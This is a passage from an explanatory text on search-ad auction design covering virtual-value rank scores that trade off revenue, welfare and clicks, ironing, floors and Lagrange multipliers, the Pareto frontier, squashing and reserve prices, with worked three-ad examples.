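The platform maximizes this average by making the sum as large as possible for every combination of values. For given values, it does this by sorting the ads by their score wψ(v), highest first. Suppose an ad with a score of 0.2 is in a slot with effect 1, and an ad with a score of 0.3 is directly below it in a slot with effect 0.5. Swapping them adds (0.3 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to the sum. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order improves the total in the same way, so the sorted order is best.

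An ad with a negative score lowers the sum in any slot, so the platform does better by leaving the slot empty. Because w is positive, the sign of the score depends only on ψ(b). So if all values come from the same distribution, the platform needs only one per-click reserve price, the bid r at which ψ(r) = 0.

So far the formula uses true values, which the platform doesn't know. If ψ never falls as the bid rises, the ranking is monotone, so Myerson payments make truthful bidding optimal and the platform can use bids in place of values.

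The full proof has one more term, which subtracts α times the profit of an advertiser with the lowest possible value. Participation is voluntary, so this profit can't be negative, and the best choice for the platform is to make it zero. For example, if values are never below $2, no advertiser should pay less than $2 per click, even if ψ is positive at $2 and every ad is eligible.

Restricting the search to truthful auctions does not lower the best result the platform can achieve. Take any other auction in which each advertiser follows its best bidding strategy. The platform could instead ask advertisers for their values, work out the bids they would have made, and apply the original auction's rules to those bids. Lying would only change an advertiser's bid in the original auction, which could not benefit it, so honest reports would be an equilibrium with the same outcome. Myerson calls this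 the revelation principle.

Revenue and welfare are both linear in the allocation, so one score can represent any weighted sum of them. Bachrach and colleagues credit this observation to Likhodedov and Sandholm (2003), who used it in auctions of several identical items. According to Diakonikolas, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency-Revenue Trade-offs in Auctions*, Likhodedov and Sandholm modified Myerson's auction to maximize revenue plus a multiple of welfare. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Refine Predictions Ad Infinitum?*, prove the revenue–welfare case for position auctions and trace the form of the solution to Myerson and Satterthwaite's work on trade between one buyer and one seller. Bachrach and colleagues add clicks, and any other goal that is linear in the click probabilities would fit in the same way.

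The result also extends to choosing among page layouts, such as one large image ad or several text ads. Bachrach and colleagues show that the platform should compute the highest possible total of wψ(b)x for each layout and use the layout where it is largest. Iyengar and Kumar solve the pure revenue case for ads whose click probabilities don't split into an ad effect and a slot effect. In that case, the platform chooses the assignment of ads to slots with the highest total virtual value, which sorting may not find.

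### The score for uniform values

If values are uniform on [0, 1], then φ(b) = 2b − 1 and

ψ(b) = α(2b − 1) + βb + γ = (2α + β)b − (α − γ).

Dividing every score by the same positive number 2α + β doesn't change the order, so the platform can rank by

w(b − r), with r = (α − γ)/(2α + β),

and exclude bids below r. The reserve price does two jobs here. It keeps low bids out, and it changes the order of the ads that remain. Subtracting r costs an ad wr points, so an ad that relies on a high ad effect loses more than one that relies on a high bid.

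r is 0.5 when revenue is the only goal, 1/3 when welfare has the same weight as revenue, and zero when welfare is the only goal. Putting weight on clicks also lowers r. If values are uniform between 0 and a maximum m, the formula becomes r = (αm − γ)/(2α + β), so γ must be in the same currency as the bids. Bachrach and colleagues add that many beta distributions, a flexible family on [0, 1], have virtual values close to a straight line over much of their range. For these distributions, the score has roughly the same form.

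When all ads have the same ad effect and the same value distribution, every choice of weights ranks them by bid, and only the reserve differs. When ad effects differ, the revenue and welfare orders can differ too. With uniform values, the correction 1 − v is larger for lower values, so ad A, with a value of 0.9, has a virtual value of 0.8, while ad B, with a value of 0.6, has a virtual value of only 0.2. B's higher ad effect puts it ahead of A when ads are ranked by value, but not when they are ranked by virtual value. The welfare order is B, C, A, and the revenue order is A, C, B, with revenue scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10.

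### Three ads worked out in full

With α = β = 1 and γ = 0, the score is w(3b − 1):

- A: 0.2 × (2.7 − 1) = 0.34
- B: 0.5 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.40
- C: 0.3 × (2.1 − 1) = 0.33

B gets the top slot and A the second, an order that neither goal alone would produce. To keep the top slot, B has to beat A's score of 0.34, which takes a bid of 0.56. To keep at least the second slot, it has to beat C's 0.33, which takes 0.553. B pays each of these prices for half of its clicks, an average of 0.557. A also has to beat C's 0.33, but with a lower ad effect. Solving 0.2 × (3c − 1) = 0.33 gives A a price of 0.883, just below its value.

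If the platform counts each click as worth an extra 0.5, the score becomes w(3b − 0.5), which gives 0.44 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.48 for C. C replaces A in the second slot. B's critical bids are 0.487 and 0.46, which average 0.473, and C pays 0.656.

The table adds the auctions that maximize welfare alone and revenue alone. Clicks, welfare and revenue are per page view.

| α, β, γ | Score | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Clicks | Welfare | Revenue |
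|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | wb | B at 0.390 | C at 0.600 | 0.65 | 0.405 | 0.285 |
| 1, 0, 0 | w(b − 1/2) | A at 0.775 | C at 0.667 | 0.35 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 1, 1, 0 | w(b − 1/3) | B at 0.557 | A at 0.883 | 0.60 | 0.390 | 0.367 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | w(b − 1/6) | B at 0.473 | C at 0.656 | 0.65 | 0.405 | 0.335 |

Adding the click weight raises clicks from 0.60 to 0.65 and welfare from 0.390 to 0.405, while revenue falls from 0.367 to 0.335. Most of the lost revenue comes from B, which stays in the top slot but pays less. Under the score w(b − r), an ad's critical bid against rival j is

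(wⱼ/w)bⱼ + r(1 − wⱼ/w).

If the ad has a higher ad effect than its rival, as B does, a lower r reduces its price.

Oddly, the auction designed for revenue alone earns the least in this table. The reason is that the platform has to fix its rule before it knows the values, and these happen to be values for which that rule does badly. Keeping the same three ad effects but averaging over all the values the advertisers could have gives the expected order:

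| α, β, γ | Clicks | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.573 | 0.358 | 0.142 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.477 | 0.339 | 0.201 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.354 | 0.172 |

Compared with maximizing revenue alone, giving welfare equal weight lowers revenue by about 6 percent and raises welfare by about 12 percent and clicks by about 21 percent. Adding the click weight of 0.5 lowers revenue by another 15 percent and raises welfare by another 5 percent and clicks by another 13 percent. The first step loses less revenue because a small change in r barely affects revenue near its maximum.

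### When the click weight exceeds the revenue weight

In the uniform case, r reaches zero when γ equals α. The platform then ranks by wb without a reserve, as it would to maximise welfare alone, and β no longer matters. Up to that point, raising γ increases average clicks and average welfare but lowers revenue. Beyond it, r is negative, and welfare falls along with revenue because the platform starts to favour ads that users click over ads whose clicks are worth more to advertisers. As γ grows further, the ranking approaches one based on w alone.

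With a negative r, even a bid of zero has a positive score, so no ad is excluded while slots remain. Some clicks can also become free. In the three-ad example, setting α = β = 1 and γ = 4 gives r = −1 and the score w(b + 1). B scores 0.80, C 0.51 and A 0.38, so the same two ads appear as with γ = 0.5. But B now needs to bid only 0.02 to keep the top slot, and it would keep the second slot even with a bid of zero, so the clicks it would get there are free. B pays an average of 0.01 per click and C pays 0.267. Revenue is 0.045, compared with 0.335 at γ = 0.5, and the number of clicks does not increase.

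The currency determines how extreme such a weight is. If values run from $0 to $10 and α is 1, r is negative only when the platform values each click at more than $10, on top of what the advertiser pays.

### Independent values and a known distribution

The proof assumes that advertisers' values are independent, so knowing one advertiser's value doesn't help predict another's. Myerson calls this a strong assumption and gives an example where it fails. Two bidders each value an object at either $10 or $100, and whatever one bidder's value is, the other's is the same with probability 2/3. The seller charges a high-value winner the full $100. Anyone who reports $10 must also accept a side bet, which pays them $15 if the other bidder reports $10 and charges them $30 if the other reports $100. The bet is worth zero on average to a bidder whose value really is $10. A bidder who values the object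 at $100 but reports $10 expects to lose $15 on the bet, which exactly offsets the expected gain from possibly getting the object cheaply. The seller therefore collects the object's whole value, $70 on average, and the bidders make no profit on average.

Ad platforms are unlikely to charge losing advertisers for such bets. If the seller is not allowed to pay bidders, the most it can earn in this example is $66.67. The example shows that a score based on φ may no longer be the best choice when values are dependent. An auction that uses such a score is still truthful, because Myerson payments make honest bidding best whatever the rivals bid.

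A wrong estimate of the distribution also lowers the objective the platform achieves. Honest bidding remains optimal, because, as Myerson points out, the density doesn't appear in the payment formula. Suppose the platform believes that values are uniform on [0, 1], but they are really uniform on [0, 0.8]. It would ask a lone advertiser for 0.5 instead of 0.4, and its average revenue would be 0.1875 instead of 0.20. If values are really uniform on [0, 0.5], it would sell nothing, although a price of 0.25 would earn 0.125 on average. Only the revenue term depends on F, so an error matters more when α is larger relative to the other weights.

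Because the platform knows w when it computes the score, it should use the distribution of values among ads with the same w if values and ad effects are correlated. The reserve can then differ between ads that users click often and ads they seldom click.

### When the virtual value falls

The remaining premise is regularity, meaning that the virtual value φ never falls as the value rises. Bachrach and colleagues assume it, but it does not hold in one of their simulations. That simulation uses a lognormal distribution of values that Lahaie and Pennock fitted to Yahoo! data for one query, and φ falls over part of the range.

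Regularity is sufficient but not necessary for a monotone ranking, because only the score ψ has to avoid falling as the bid rises. The slope of ψ is αφ′(b) + β, so if φ never falls faster than m per unit of bid, a welfare weight β of at least αm is enough. The click weight adds a constant to ψ, so changing it can't make the ranking monotone.

It can even do harm. Consider values between 0 and 99 with 1 − F(v) = (10/√(1 + v) − 1)/9, so that most are small and a few very large. The virtual value is

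φ(v) = 0.2(1 + v)^1.5 − v − 2,

which falls from −1.8 at v = 0 to about −4.7 at v = 10 and then rises, passing zero near v = 26. If revenue is the only goal, the fall is harmless, because φ is negative throughout that range and none of those ads would appear. With α = 1 and γ = 3, part of the range becomes positive. An ad with a bid of 1 then has a positive ψ, and one with a bid of 10 has a negative ψ, so raising the bid can remove the ad from the page. No payments make that truthful. The steepest fall of φ is 0.7 per unit, so a welfare weight of 0.7 or more repairs the score for any γ.

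Adding a welfare weight doesn't always make the rank score increase with the bid. Bulow and Roberts give an example that amounts to a bidder whose value is uniform between $20 and $60 with 80 percent probability and uniform between $60 and $100 with 20 percent probability. The virtual value is 2v − 70 below $60 and 2v − 100 above it, so it drops from 50 to 20 at $60. The welfare term βb is continuous, so no finite β can cancel the drop.

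Ironing fixes this by replacing the falling part of the curve, and some of the rising part on either side, with a flat stretch at its average height. In this example, every value between $55 and $70 gets a virtual value of 40. Within that range, a higher bid no longer improves the ad's rank. The platform has to break ties without looking at the bids, for instance at random.

Ironing loses no revenue compared with any other monotone ranking. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) proves this with a curve R(q), the revenue from the posted price at which a lone advertiser buys with probability q. The virtual value is the slope of this curve, so the curve dips where the virtual value falls as the advertiser's value rises. Ironing replaces the dip with a straight line, whose slope is the ironed virtual value. In the example, a price of $70 sells 15 percent of the time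 and earns $10.50 on average, while a price of $55 sells 30 percent of the time and earns $16.50. The line between these points rises by $6 over 0.15, so the ironed virtual value is $40.

The revenue of any monotone ranking is a weighted sum of points on R, with a positive weight only where the click probability changes. The ironed curve is never below R, so the same sum on the ironed curve is an upper limit on revenue. Under the ironed ranking, the click probability is constant wherever the two curves differ, so those points get no weight and the ranking's revenue equals the upper limit.

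A platform with several goals should iron the combined score ψ, as Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen note for revenue and welfare. Ironing φ first and then adding the other terms would also give a monotone score, but generally not the best one. With equal weights on revenue and welfare, the flat stretch in the example runs only from $56.67 to $66.67, because the welfare term already offsets part of the fall in φ.

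A negative α, which puts more weight on advertisers' profit than on revenue, can make the score fall as bids rise, even when values are regular. Muto, Shirata and Yamashita (2018), in *Revenue-capped efficient auctions*, call a designer with such weights "pro-buyer". For uniform values, the slope of the score is 2α + β. Revenue has weight α + β and profit has weight β, so the slope is negative once profit has more than twice the weight of revenue. The platform would also gain from handing money to advertisers, so the problem has no solution unless those payments are limited.

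## Choosing the weights: minimum targets and the Pareto frontier

A platform that knows its weights α, β and γ can compute its rank score, but few platforms know what a click is worth to them. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that a more natural question in practice is how to make the system one percent better for users without losing revenue. To answer it, the platform maximizes one goal subject to minimum targets, or floors, on the others. The solution is again an auction that maximizes a weighted sum, with weights determined by the floors.

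### One percent more clicks

Suppose a platform serves two equally common queries, A and B. Each has one slot and one advertiser, and users always click the ad when it appears. The advertiser's value per click is uniform between $0 and $1 on query A and between $0 and $2 on query B. The platform charges 50 cents per click on both. The ad then appears half the time on A and three quarters of the time on B, so one search of each kind together bring an average of 1.25 clicks and $0.625 in revenue.

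With a weight of 1 on revenue and γ on clicks, the score is 2b − 1 + γ on A and 2b − 2 + γ on B. The ad appears if its score is positive, so the prices are (1 − γ)/2 and (2 − γ)/2. For γ up to 1, this gives

- clicks = 1 + 0.75γ
- revenue = 0.75 − 0.375γ²

for one search of each kind. One percent more clicks means 1.2625, which requires γ = $0.35.

| Auction | γ | Price on A | Price on B | Clicks | Revenue |
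|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for both queries | – | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1.25 | $0.625 |
| One percent more clicks, highest revenue | $0.35 | $0.325 | $0.825 | 1.2625 | $0.704 |
| Same revenue, most clicks | $0.58 | $0.21 | $0.71 | 1.43 | $0.625 |

Compared with using a single price, the platform can raise clicks by one percent and revenue by 13 percent, or keep revenue the same and raise clicks by almost 15 percent. It can do this only because the single price is not on the Pareto frontier. The other two auctions are on the frontier, so once the platform uses either one, it can get more clicks only by giving up revenue.

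### Lagrange multipliers as exchange rates

Write R for revenue, C for clicks and θ for the floor on clicks. The standard method replaces the floor with a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximizes

R + λ(C − θ).

The objective subtracts λ for each click below the target θ and adds λ for each click above it. Since λθ is constant, maximizing this objective is the same as maximizing R + λC, so λ acts as the weight on clicks.

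Suppose an auction maximizes R + λC and brings exactly θ clicks. Any other auction that meets the floor of θ clicks brings at least as many, so if it also earned more revenue, its weighted sum would be higher, which is impossible. The first auction therefore earns the most revenue possible while meeting the floor.

The platform can find λ by raising it from zero until the floor is met. This works because clicks never fall as λ rises. If one auction is best at λ and another, with R′ and C′, is best at a higher λ′, then

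R + λC ≥ R′ + λC′ and R′ + λ′C′ ≥ R + λ′C.

Adding these inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(C′ − C) ≥ 0, so C′ is at least C. If the auction already meets the floor at λ = 0, λ stays at zero and the floor doesn't change the outcome.

The multiplier is also the revenue the platform gives up per extra click at that point on the frontier. Raising the click floor by another hundredth of a click costs about 0.36 cents at γ = $0.35 and about 0.58 cents at γ = $0.58. If the platform instead maximizes clicks subject to a revenue floor, the multiplier is in clicks per dollar. In the last row of the table it is 1/0.577 = 1.73, and the ranking is the same.

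Theorem 4.3 of Bachrach and colleagues covers any number of floors. The platform maximizes a weighted sum with weights α₀, β₀ and γ₀, and each floor k requires that

αₖ × revenue + βₖ × welfare + γₖ × clicks ≥ θₖ.

The solution then also maximizes a weighted sum without any floors, whose weights are

α* = α₀ + Σ λₖαₖ, β* = β₀ + Σ λₖβₖ, γ* = γ₀ + Σ λₖγₖ.

The proof uses two conditions. First, the set of allowed auctions must be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two allowed auctions is also allowed. This holds if the platform may choose between auctions by lottery. Second, at least one allowed auction must be strictly feasible, meaning that it exceeds every minimum target.

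The second condition rules out floors that are only just attainable. Suppose there is a single advertiser, with a value drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and users always click its ad. With weights of 1 on revenue and β on welfare, the best price is r = 1/(2 + β), and welfare is (1 − r²)/2. A welfare floor of 0.499 requires a β of about 20. A floor of 0.5, the maximum, requires a price of zero, which no finite β produces. The platform can get this auction from a weighted sum only by dropping revenue from the objective. Bachrach and colleagues briefly argue that in such cases there is essentially one solution left and that it determines the weights.

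Minimum targets for the three goals can only raise the weights, but a cap can lower them. Muto and colleagues study auctions that maximize welfare under a cap on revenue. The cap's multiplier enters the objective with a minus sign, so the revenue weight becomes negative, which is the pro-buyer case discussed earlier.

Floors can be as hard to choose as weights. Carrion, Wang and colleagues describe both approaches in *Blending Advertising with Organic Content in E-commerce via Virtual Bids*, their account of ad placement at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They found it hard for decision-makers to say what a click is worth in money. A common alternative is to set a floor at some fraction of the highest achievable click rate, but then someone has to choose the fraction. When the market changes, a fixed weight keeps the exchange rate between clicks and money constant and lets the number of clicks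 vary, while a fixed floor guarantees a minimum level of clicks, even if that means giving up more revenue or welfare.

### Why the frontier is concave

In the example with two queries, revenue on the frontier is 0.75 − (2/3)(C − 1)², where C is the number of clicks, between 1 and 1.75. Increasing clicks from 1 to 1.1 reduces revenue by less than a cent, while increasing them from 1.6 to 1.7 reduces it by almost nine cents. The frontier is concave, so each additional click costs at least as much revenue as the one before.

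Bachrach and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.4 that the frontier for all three goals is concave. This is because the platform can choose between auctions at random. Suppose it runs auction X on a random half of its page views and auction Y on the rest. If both are truthful, the combination is truthful too, because bids don't affect which auction the platform runs. Its average revenue, welfare and clicks are halfway between those of X and Y. By changing the split, the platform can reach any other point on the straight line between them, so the frontier cannot fall below that line.

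Weights can reach the whole frontier because of this shape. At any point on a concave curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and is nowhere below it. The line's slope gives the weights for which that point is best. With three goals, the line becomes a plane. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen accordingly treat the auctions that maximize a weighted average of revenue and welfare as the Pareto-optimal ones.

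If the frontier has a straight segment, one choice of weights makes every point on that segment equally good. Those weights then don't identify a single auction, and the platform may need to randomize between two auctions to meet its minimum target exactly.

### A guaranteed share of each maximum

For any three fractions α, β and γ that add up to one, there is a deterministic auction, one without lotteries, that achieves at least a fraction α of the maximum revenue, β of the maximum welfare and γ of the maximum clicks. Bachrach and colleagues state this as Corollary 4.5, without a separate proof.

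The result would be almost immediate if the auction didn't have to be deterministic. The platform could run the revenue-maximizing auction with probability α, the welfare-maximizing one with probability β and the click-maximizing one with probability γ. The first alone would contribute a fraction α of the maximum revenue, and the other two couldn't reduce it. The same goes for welfare and clicks.

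The guarantee is therefore weak. The earlier example with three ads and two slots had average maxima of 0.214 for revenue and 0.358 for welfare, and ranking by ad effect alone gives the maximum of 0.65 clicks. With α = β = γ = 1/3, the corollary promises a third of each:

| Auction | Share of maximum revenue | Share of maximum welfare | Share of maximum clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 33% | 33% | 33% |
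| Equal lottery over the three auctions | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Score with α = β = 1, γ = 0.5 | 80% | 99% | 83% |

Even the lottery does much better than the guarantee. The weighted score earns about 45 percent more revenue than the lottery, with almost the same number of clicks.

*Simple, Optimal and Efficient Auctions*, by Daskalakis and Pierrakos, collects stronger guarantees for revenue and welfare when a single item is sold. If at least two bidders draw their values independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction without a reserve achieves the maximum welfare and at least half of the maximum revenue. By Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, this auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the best auction with n − 1. The best auction with n − 1 bidders earns at least (n − 1)/n of the maximum revenue with n, because the seller could draw the missing bid at random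 and lose only that bidder's share of the payments. With ten bidders, the second-price auction therefore earns at least 90 percent of the maximum revenue.

When bidders' values come from different distributions, the second-price auction can earn far less revenue than the maximum. If one bidder's value lies between $100 and $101 and all the others' lie between $0 and $1, the price never exceeds $1, although the item would always sell with a reserve of $100. Daskalakis and Pierrakos show that a second-price auction with a suitable reserve for each bidder achieves a fraction p of the maximum welfare and (1 − p)/4 of the maximum revenue, for any p between 0 and 1. Setting p to 1/5 gives 20 percent of each. This is weaker than a lottery's guarantee of p and 1 − p, but the auction is simple and needs no lottery.

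Their paper also gives an example in which giving up a little revenue raises welfare a lot. A single bidder's value is $0.99, $1.99 and so on up to a limit, here $999.99. For each whole number i from 1 to 1,000, the value is at least i − 0.01 dollars with probability 1/i. The revenue-maximizing price is $999.99, which sells one time in a thousand and earns just under $1 on average. A price of $0.99 always sells and earns $0.99, so choosing it gives up one percent of revenue and raises welfare from about $1 to about $7.50.

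### A cap on the number of ads

A platform may prefer to protect users by limiting how many ads it shows. Theorem 4.6 of Bachrach and colleagues finds the best auction under a cap on the average number of ads per search. It assumes one slot per query. Query j occurs with probability qⱼ, and its slot has effect sⱼ. Since x is the slot effect an ad receives, x/sⱼ is the probability that it appears, and the average number of ads per search is

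Σ qⱼE[Σ xᵢ/sⱼ],

where the outer sum runs over queries and the inner one over the ads competing on query j. Charging λ for every ad shown turns the objective into

Σ qⱼE[Σ (wᵢψᵢ(bᵢ) − λ/sⱼ)xᵢ].

The slot goes to the ad with the highest score, provided that wψ(b) is at least λ/sⱼ. Multiplying by sⱼ gives the condition sⱼwψ(b) ≥ λ, which means that showing the ad once must add at least λ to the platform's objective. This minimum is the same for all queries, even if the platform weights its goals differently across queries, because an ad it leaves out on one query can be shown on another instead.

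The decision to show an ad depends on the ad effect w only when there is a cap, because an ad that users seldom click then uses up as much of the allowance as one they click often. Without a cap, a per-click reserve is enough.

If welfare is the only goal, ψ(b) is b, and the condition is the ordinary per-impression reserve on b × w, except that the minimum varies with the slot effect. With λ = $0.025, the minimum is $0.025 on a query whose slot effect is 1 and $0.05 on one whose slot effect is 0.5, so an ad with b × w = $0.03 appears only on the first query. If revenue is the only goal and values are uniform on [0, 1], the condition becomes w(2b − 1) ≥ λ/s, which combines a per-click reserve of 0.5 with a minimum score.

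Roberts and colleagues found that per-impression reserves are a poor tool for trading revenue against other goals. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns a platform that wants to limit the number of ads. By the same reasoning, a platform with several slots on a page sorts the ads by score and fills slots from the top until sₖwψ(b) for the next ad falls below λ, so the minimum score is higher for slots lower on the page.

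### When lotteries are not allowed

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, for two bidders competing for one item, it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic truthful auction can achieve both a given level of welfare and a given level of revenue. No one knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, so this result seems to conflict with how easy it is to compute a weighted score and sort.

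The difference is in the assumptions. Their bidders have independent, regular values, as in the score rule, but the values are discrete: each bidder has a finite list of possible values. Without lotteries, the frontier can then have dents that no weights can reach. In their small example, bidder 1 values the item at 11 or 20 and bidder 2 values it at 2 or 5, with the higher value twice as likely in both cases. On the deterministic frontier, bidder 1 always wins if its value is 20. The auctions differ in what happens when its value is 11:

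| Winner when bidder 1's value is 11 | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 if its value is 5, otherwise nobody | 14.44 | 14.44 |
| Always bidder 2 | 14.67 | 14.00 |
| Bidder 2 if its value is 5, otherwise bidder 1 | 15.67 | 13.67 |
| Bidder 1 if bidder 2's value is 5, otherwise nobody | 15.78 | 11.78 |
| Always bidder 1 | 17.00 | 11.00 |

The platform would not choose the second or fourth auction under any weights on revenue and welfare. If it requires welfare of at least 15.7 and rules out lotteries, the fourth auction is its best choice and earns 11.78. With a lottery, it could run the third auction with probability 11/12 and the last auction with probability 1/12. This would achieve the same welfare as the fourth auction and earn 13.44.

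The number of such auctions can grow exponentially as the lists of values get longer. A simplified version of the hardness proof encodes the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a near-tie between the bidders, and choosing one winner over the other changes welfare by a tiny amount proportional to that number, so reaching an exact welfare target means solving the puzzle. The difficulty depends on the target being exact. For two bidders, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a reasonably fast method that gets as close to the frontier as desired, even when values are correlated. They also show that every point on the frontier is easy to compute when lotteries are allowed and values are independent.

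The dents also disappear when values are continuous. In *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove that if values are independent and regular, deterministic truthful auctions can reach every point on the revenue–welfare frontier that lotteries can. They start from any auction with lotteries and shift each bidder's chances of winning towards its higher values, keeping its overall chance the same. This can't lower welfare, and when values are regular it can't lower revenue either. The resulting allocation can be run as a simple priority ranking.

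Their theorem covers one item and leaves out clicks, but a similar conclusion holds for ads ranked by a score that strictly rises with the bid. When values are continuous, two scores tie with probability zero, so for given weights there is essentially one best auction, and it is deterministic. This also supports Corollary 4.5's use of "deterministic" in such cases.

Real bids come in whole cents, so the frontier can in principle have dents. How much they matter depends on whether the platform can randomize. An ad platform can do so easily, because it runs the same kind of auction many times a day and can apply different weights to a random share of its page views. Pierrakos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Auction Design*, calls randomized auctions the least plausible format, which is a reasonable view of a one-off sale.

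### Goals that fixed weights cannot express

Some goals depend on the averages in a nonlinear way. Carrion and colleagues, for example, choose the click weight that brings revenue and clicks as close as possible to their separate maxima, measuring each gap as a share of the maximum. In the two-query example, this rule gives about 1.44 clicks and $0.62 of revenue. A click weight of $0.59 gives the same auction, since the result is on the frontier. But the platform can't know this weight before solving the problem, and has to solve it again when values or traffic change.

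Fairness goals may concern how the totals are divided. In the same example, raising total clicks by one percent increased the share of searches with a click from 50 to 67.5 percent on query A but reduced it from 75 to about 59 percent on query B. If the platform adds a floor of 75 percent for B, it can no longer raise B's price above 50 cents. The price on A already maximizes revenue there, so any increase in clicks now reduces revenue. The floor requires a separate click weight for B instead of a single γ for all queries.

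The same applies to fairness between advertisers. A platform might want to maximize the sum of the square roots of their average profits, so that an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to an advertiser that earns little. Each advertiser then needs its own weight, which depends on the profit it ends up with.

Other goals can't be expressed as a separate score for each ad. If a second ad for the same kind of product is worth less to the user than the first, its contribution depends on what else is on the page, so the platform has to compare whole pages. A minimum target for an average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular page, so to enforce a rule such as "at least one useful ad on every page", the platform has to restrict the allocation directly.

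## Simpler ranking rules and second-price payments

To rank ads by w·ψ(b), a platform has to estimate the whole distribution of advertisers' values. Search engines have mostly used simpler scores and charged GSP prices instead of Myerson payments. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) calls GSP the prevalent format in online advertising for almost two decades. If the page has a fixed set of slots and the score is linear in the bid, GSP has an equilibrium where advertisers get the same slots and make the same payments as in the truthful auction. If different page layouts compete for the same space, GSP may have no such equilibrium, or may have a very bad equilibrium.

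### Four simpler rules

The earlier three-ad example shows how the rules differ. Ad A has a bid of 0.9 and an ad effect of 0.2, B has 0.6 and 0.5, and C has 0.7 and 0.3. Values are uniform on [0, 1], and for now all advertisers bid their values.

| Rule | Score | Ads it excludes | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score for revenue alone | w(2b − 1) | b below 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Per-click reserve of 0.5 | wb | b below 0.5 | B, C, A |
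| Per-impression reserve of 0.2 | wb | wb below 0.2 | B, C |
| Squashing with exponent ½ | √w·b | none | B, A, C |
| Reserve of 0.5 inside the score | w(b − 0.5) | b below 0.5 | A, C, B |

Neither reserve changes the order of the remaining ads, so neither can produce the revenue order. The per-click reserve at least excludes the right ads. The per-impression reserve requires bids of 1.00 from A, 0.67 from C and 0.40 from B, so it removes the ad with the highest value per click. In *Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2013) found that charging every advertiser the same per-click reserve earns much more than the quality-weighted reserves that were then common practice.

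### Squashing

Squashing ranks ads by w^κ·b, usually with κ between 0 and 1. Lahaie and Pennock (2007) proposed this family of ranking rules in *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions*. It includes Yahoo!'s original ranking (κ = 0) and Google's (κ = 1).

Raising every score to the power 1/κ doesn't change the order, so squashing is equivalent to ranking by w·b^(1/κ). With κ = ½, this means replacing the bid with its square. Squashing gives the exact order only if ψ is proportional to b^(1/κ). For revenue it generally isn't, because virtual values are negative for low bids, while b^(1/κ) is never negative. Without a reserve, squashing therefore shows ads that a revenue-maximizing platform would leave out.

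Squashing also compares bids only by their ratio. With κ = ½, an ad with half a rival's bid needs four times the ad effect to tie, whether the bids are $10 and $5 or $1 and $0.50. Under w(b − r) with r = $0.40, it needs 2.1 times the ad effect in the first case and 6 times in the second.

The GSP price of the winning ad becomes b₂(w₂/w₁)^κ. If the runner-up bids $1 with w = 0.05 and the winner has w = 0.10, the price is $0.50 at κ = 1, $0.71 at κ = ½ and $1 at κ = 0. If the two ad effects were swapped, squashing to κ = ½ would lower the price from $2 to $1.41. Squashing therefore tends to raise revenue when the top ads are the ones users click most, which is more likely if values and ad effects are positively correlated. Slides published by the American Antitrust Institute (2018) describe squashing as a form of price discrimination, because the platform can raise an advertiser's price just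 by changing how it uses the quality score.

Lahaie and Pennock prove that total clicks never fall as κ rises, and that welfare is highest at κ = 1. They suggest that a platform first decide how many clicks and how much welfare it is willing to lose, then pick the exponent κ that earns the most revenue within those limits. The platform can get the same effect without changing its ranking rule by giving advertisers credits. If an advertiser whose ad has weight w pays only a fraction c of the price, the equilibrium slots and revenue are the same as if the weight were w/c. Setting c = w for every ad under Google's ranking therefore gives the same equilibrium slots and revenue as Yahoo!'s ranking.

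### A reserve price inside the score

The revenue-maximizing auction has a reserve price and gives very low ranks to ads that barely meet it. Roberts and colleagues proposed w(b − r) as perhaps the simplest score with both features. Thompson and Leyton-Brown independently proposed the same score and called it anchoring. Lahaie and Pennock had already pointed out that a platform could subtract a discount from the weighted bid, and that the result can equal the virtual score when values are uniformly distributed.

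The rule replaces the curve ψ with a straight line, so the platform only has to choose r. As shown earlier, the straight line is exact for uniform values, but it is an approximation for other distributions.

Moving the reserve into the score can raise revenue even if r stays the same. Suppose values are uniform, r is 0.3, and two ads bid 0.9 and 0.6. The ad with the lower bid goes first under wb if its ad effect is more than 1.5 times the other's. That threshold rises to 2 under w(b − 0.3) and 4 under the revenue-maximizing score. When the ratio is between 1.5 and 2, w(b − 0.3) gives the better order for revenue because it puts the higher bid first, as the revenue-maximizing score does.

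Roberts and colleagues prove that w(b − r) is right in every such disagreement if r is low enough, meaning that the tangent to φ at any value above r crosses zero at r or higher. For uniform and exponential distributions, this condition holds for every r up to the revenue-maximizing reserve. For the beta(2, 2) distribution, which is hump-shaped on [0, 1], it holds only up to 1/3, while the revenue-maximizing reserve is about 0.42. Above the limit, some changes in order lose revenue, but the researchers still expect the rule to earn more in most cases. A platform can therefore meet a revenue target with a lower reserve, which excludes fewer ads.

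*Practical versus Optimal Mechanisms* (Shen and Tang, 2017) offers a different compromise, designed for truthful payments, that a platform could use if it does know the distribution. The rule keeps the revenue-maximizing reserve and ranks the remaining ads by a weighted average of bid and virtual value. If the bid has a share u of the weight, revenue is at least 1/(1 + u) of the maximum, so equal shares guarantee two thirds. The proof leaves out ad effects and requires that f/(1 − F) never falls as the value rises, which is stricter than regularity. For uniform values and equal shares, this rule excludes bids below 0.5, while the exact score for equal weights on revenue and welfare excludes only those below 1/3.

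### The symmetric equilibrium of GSP

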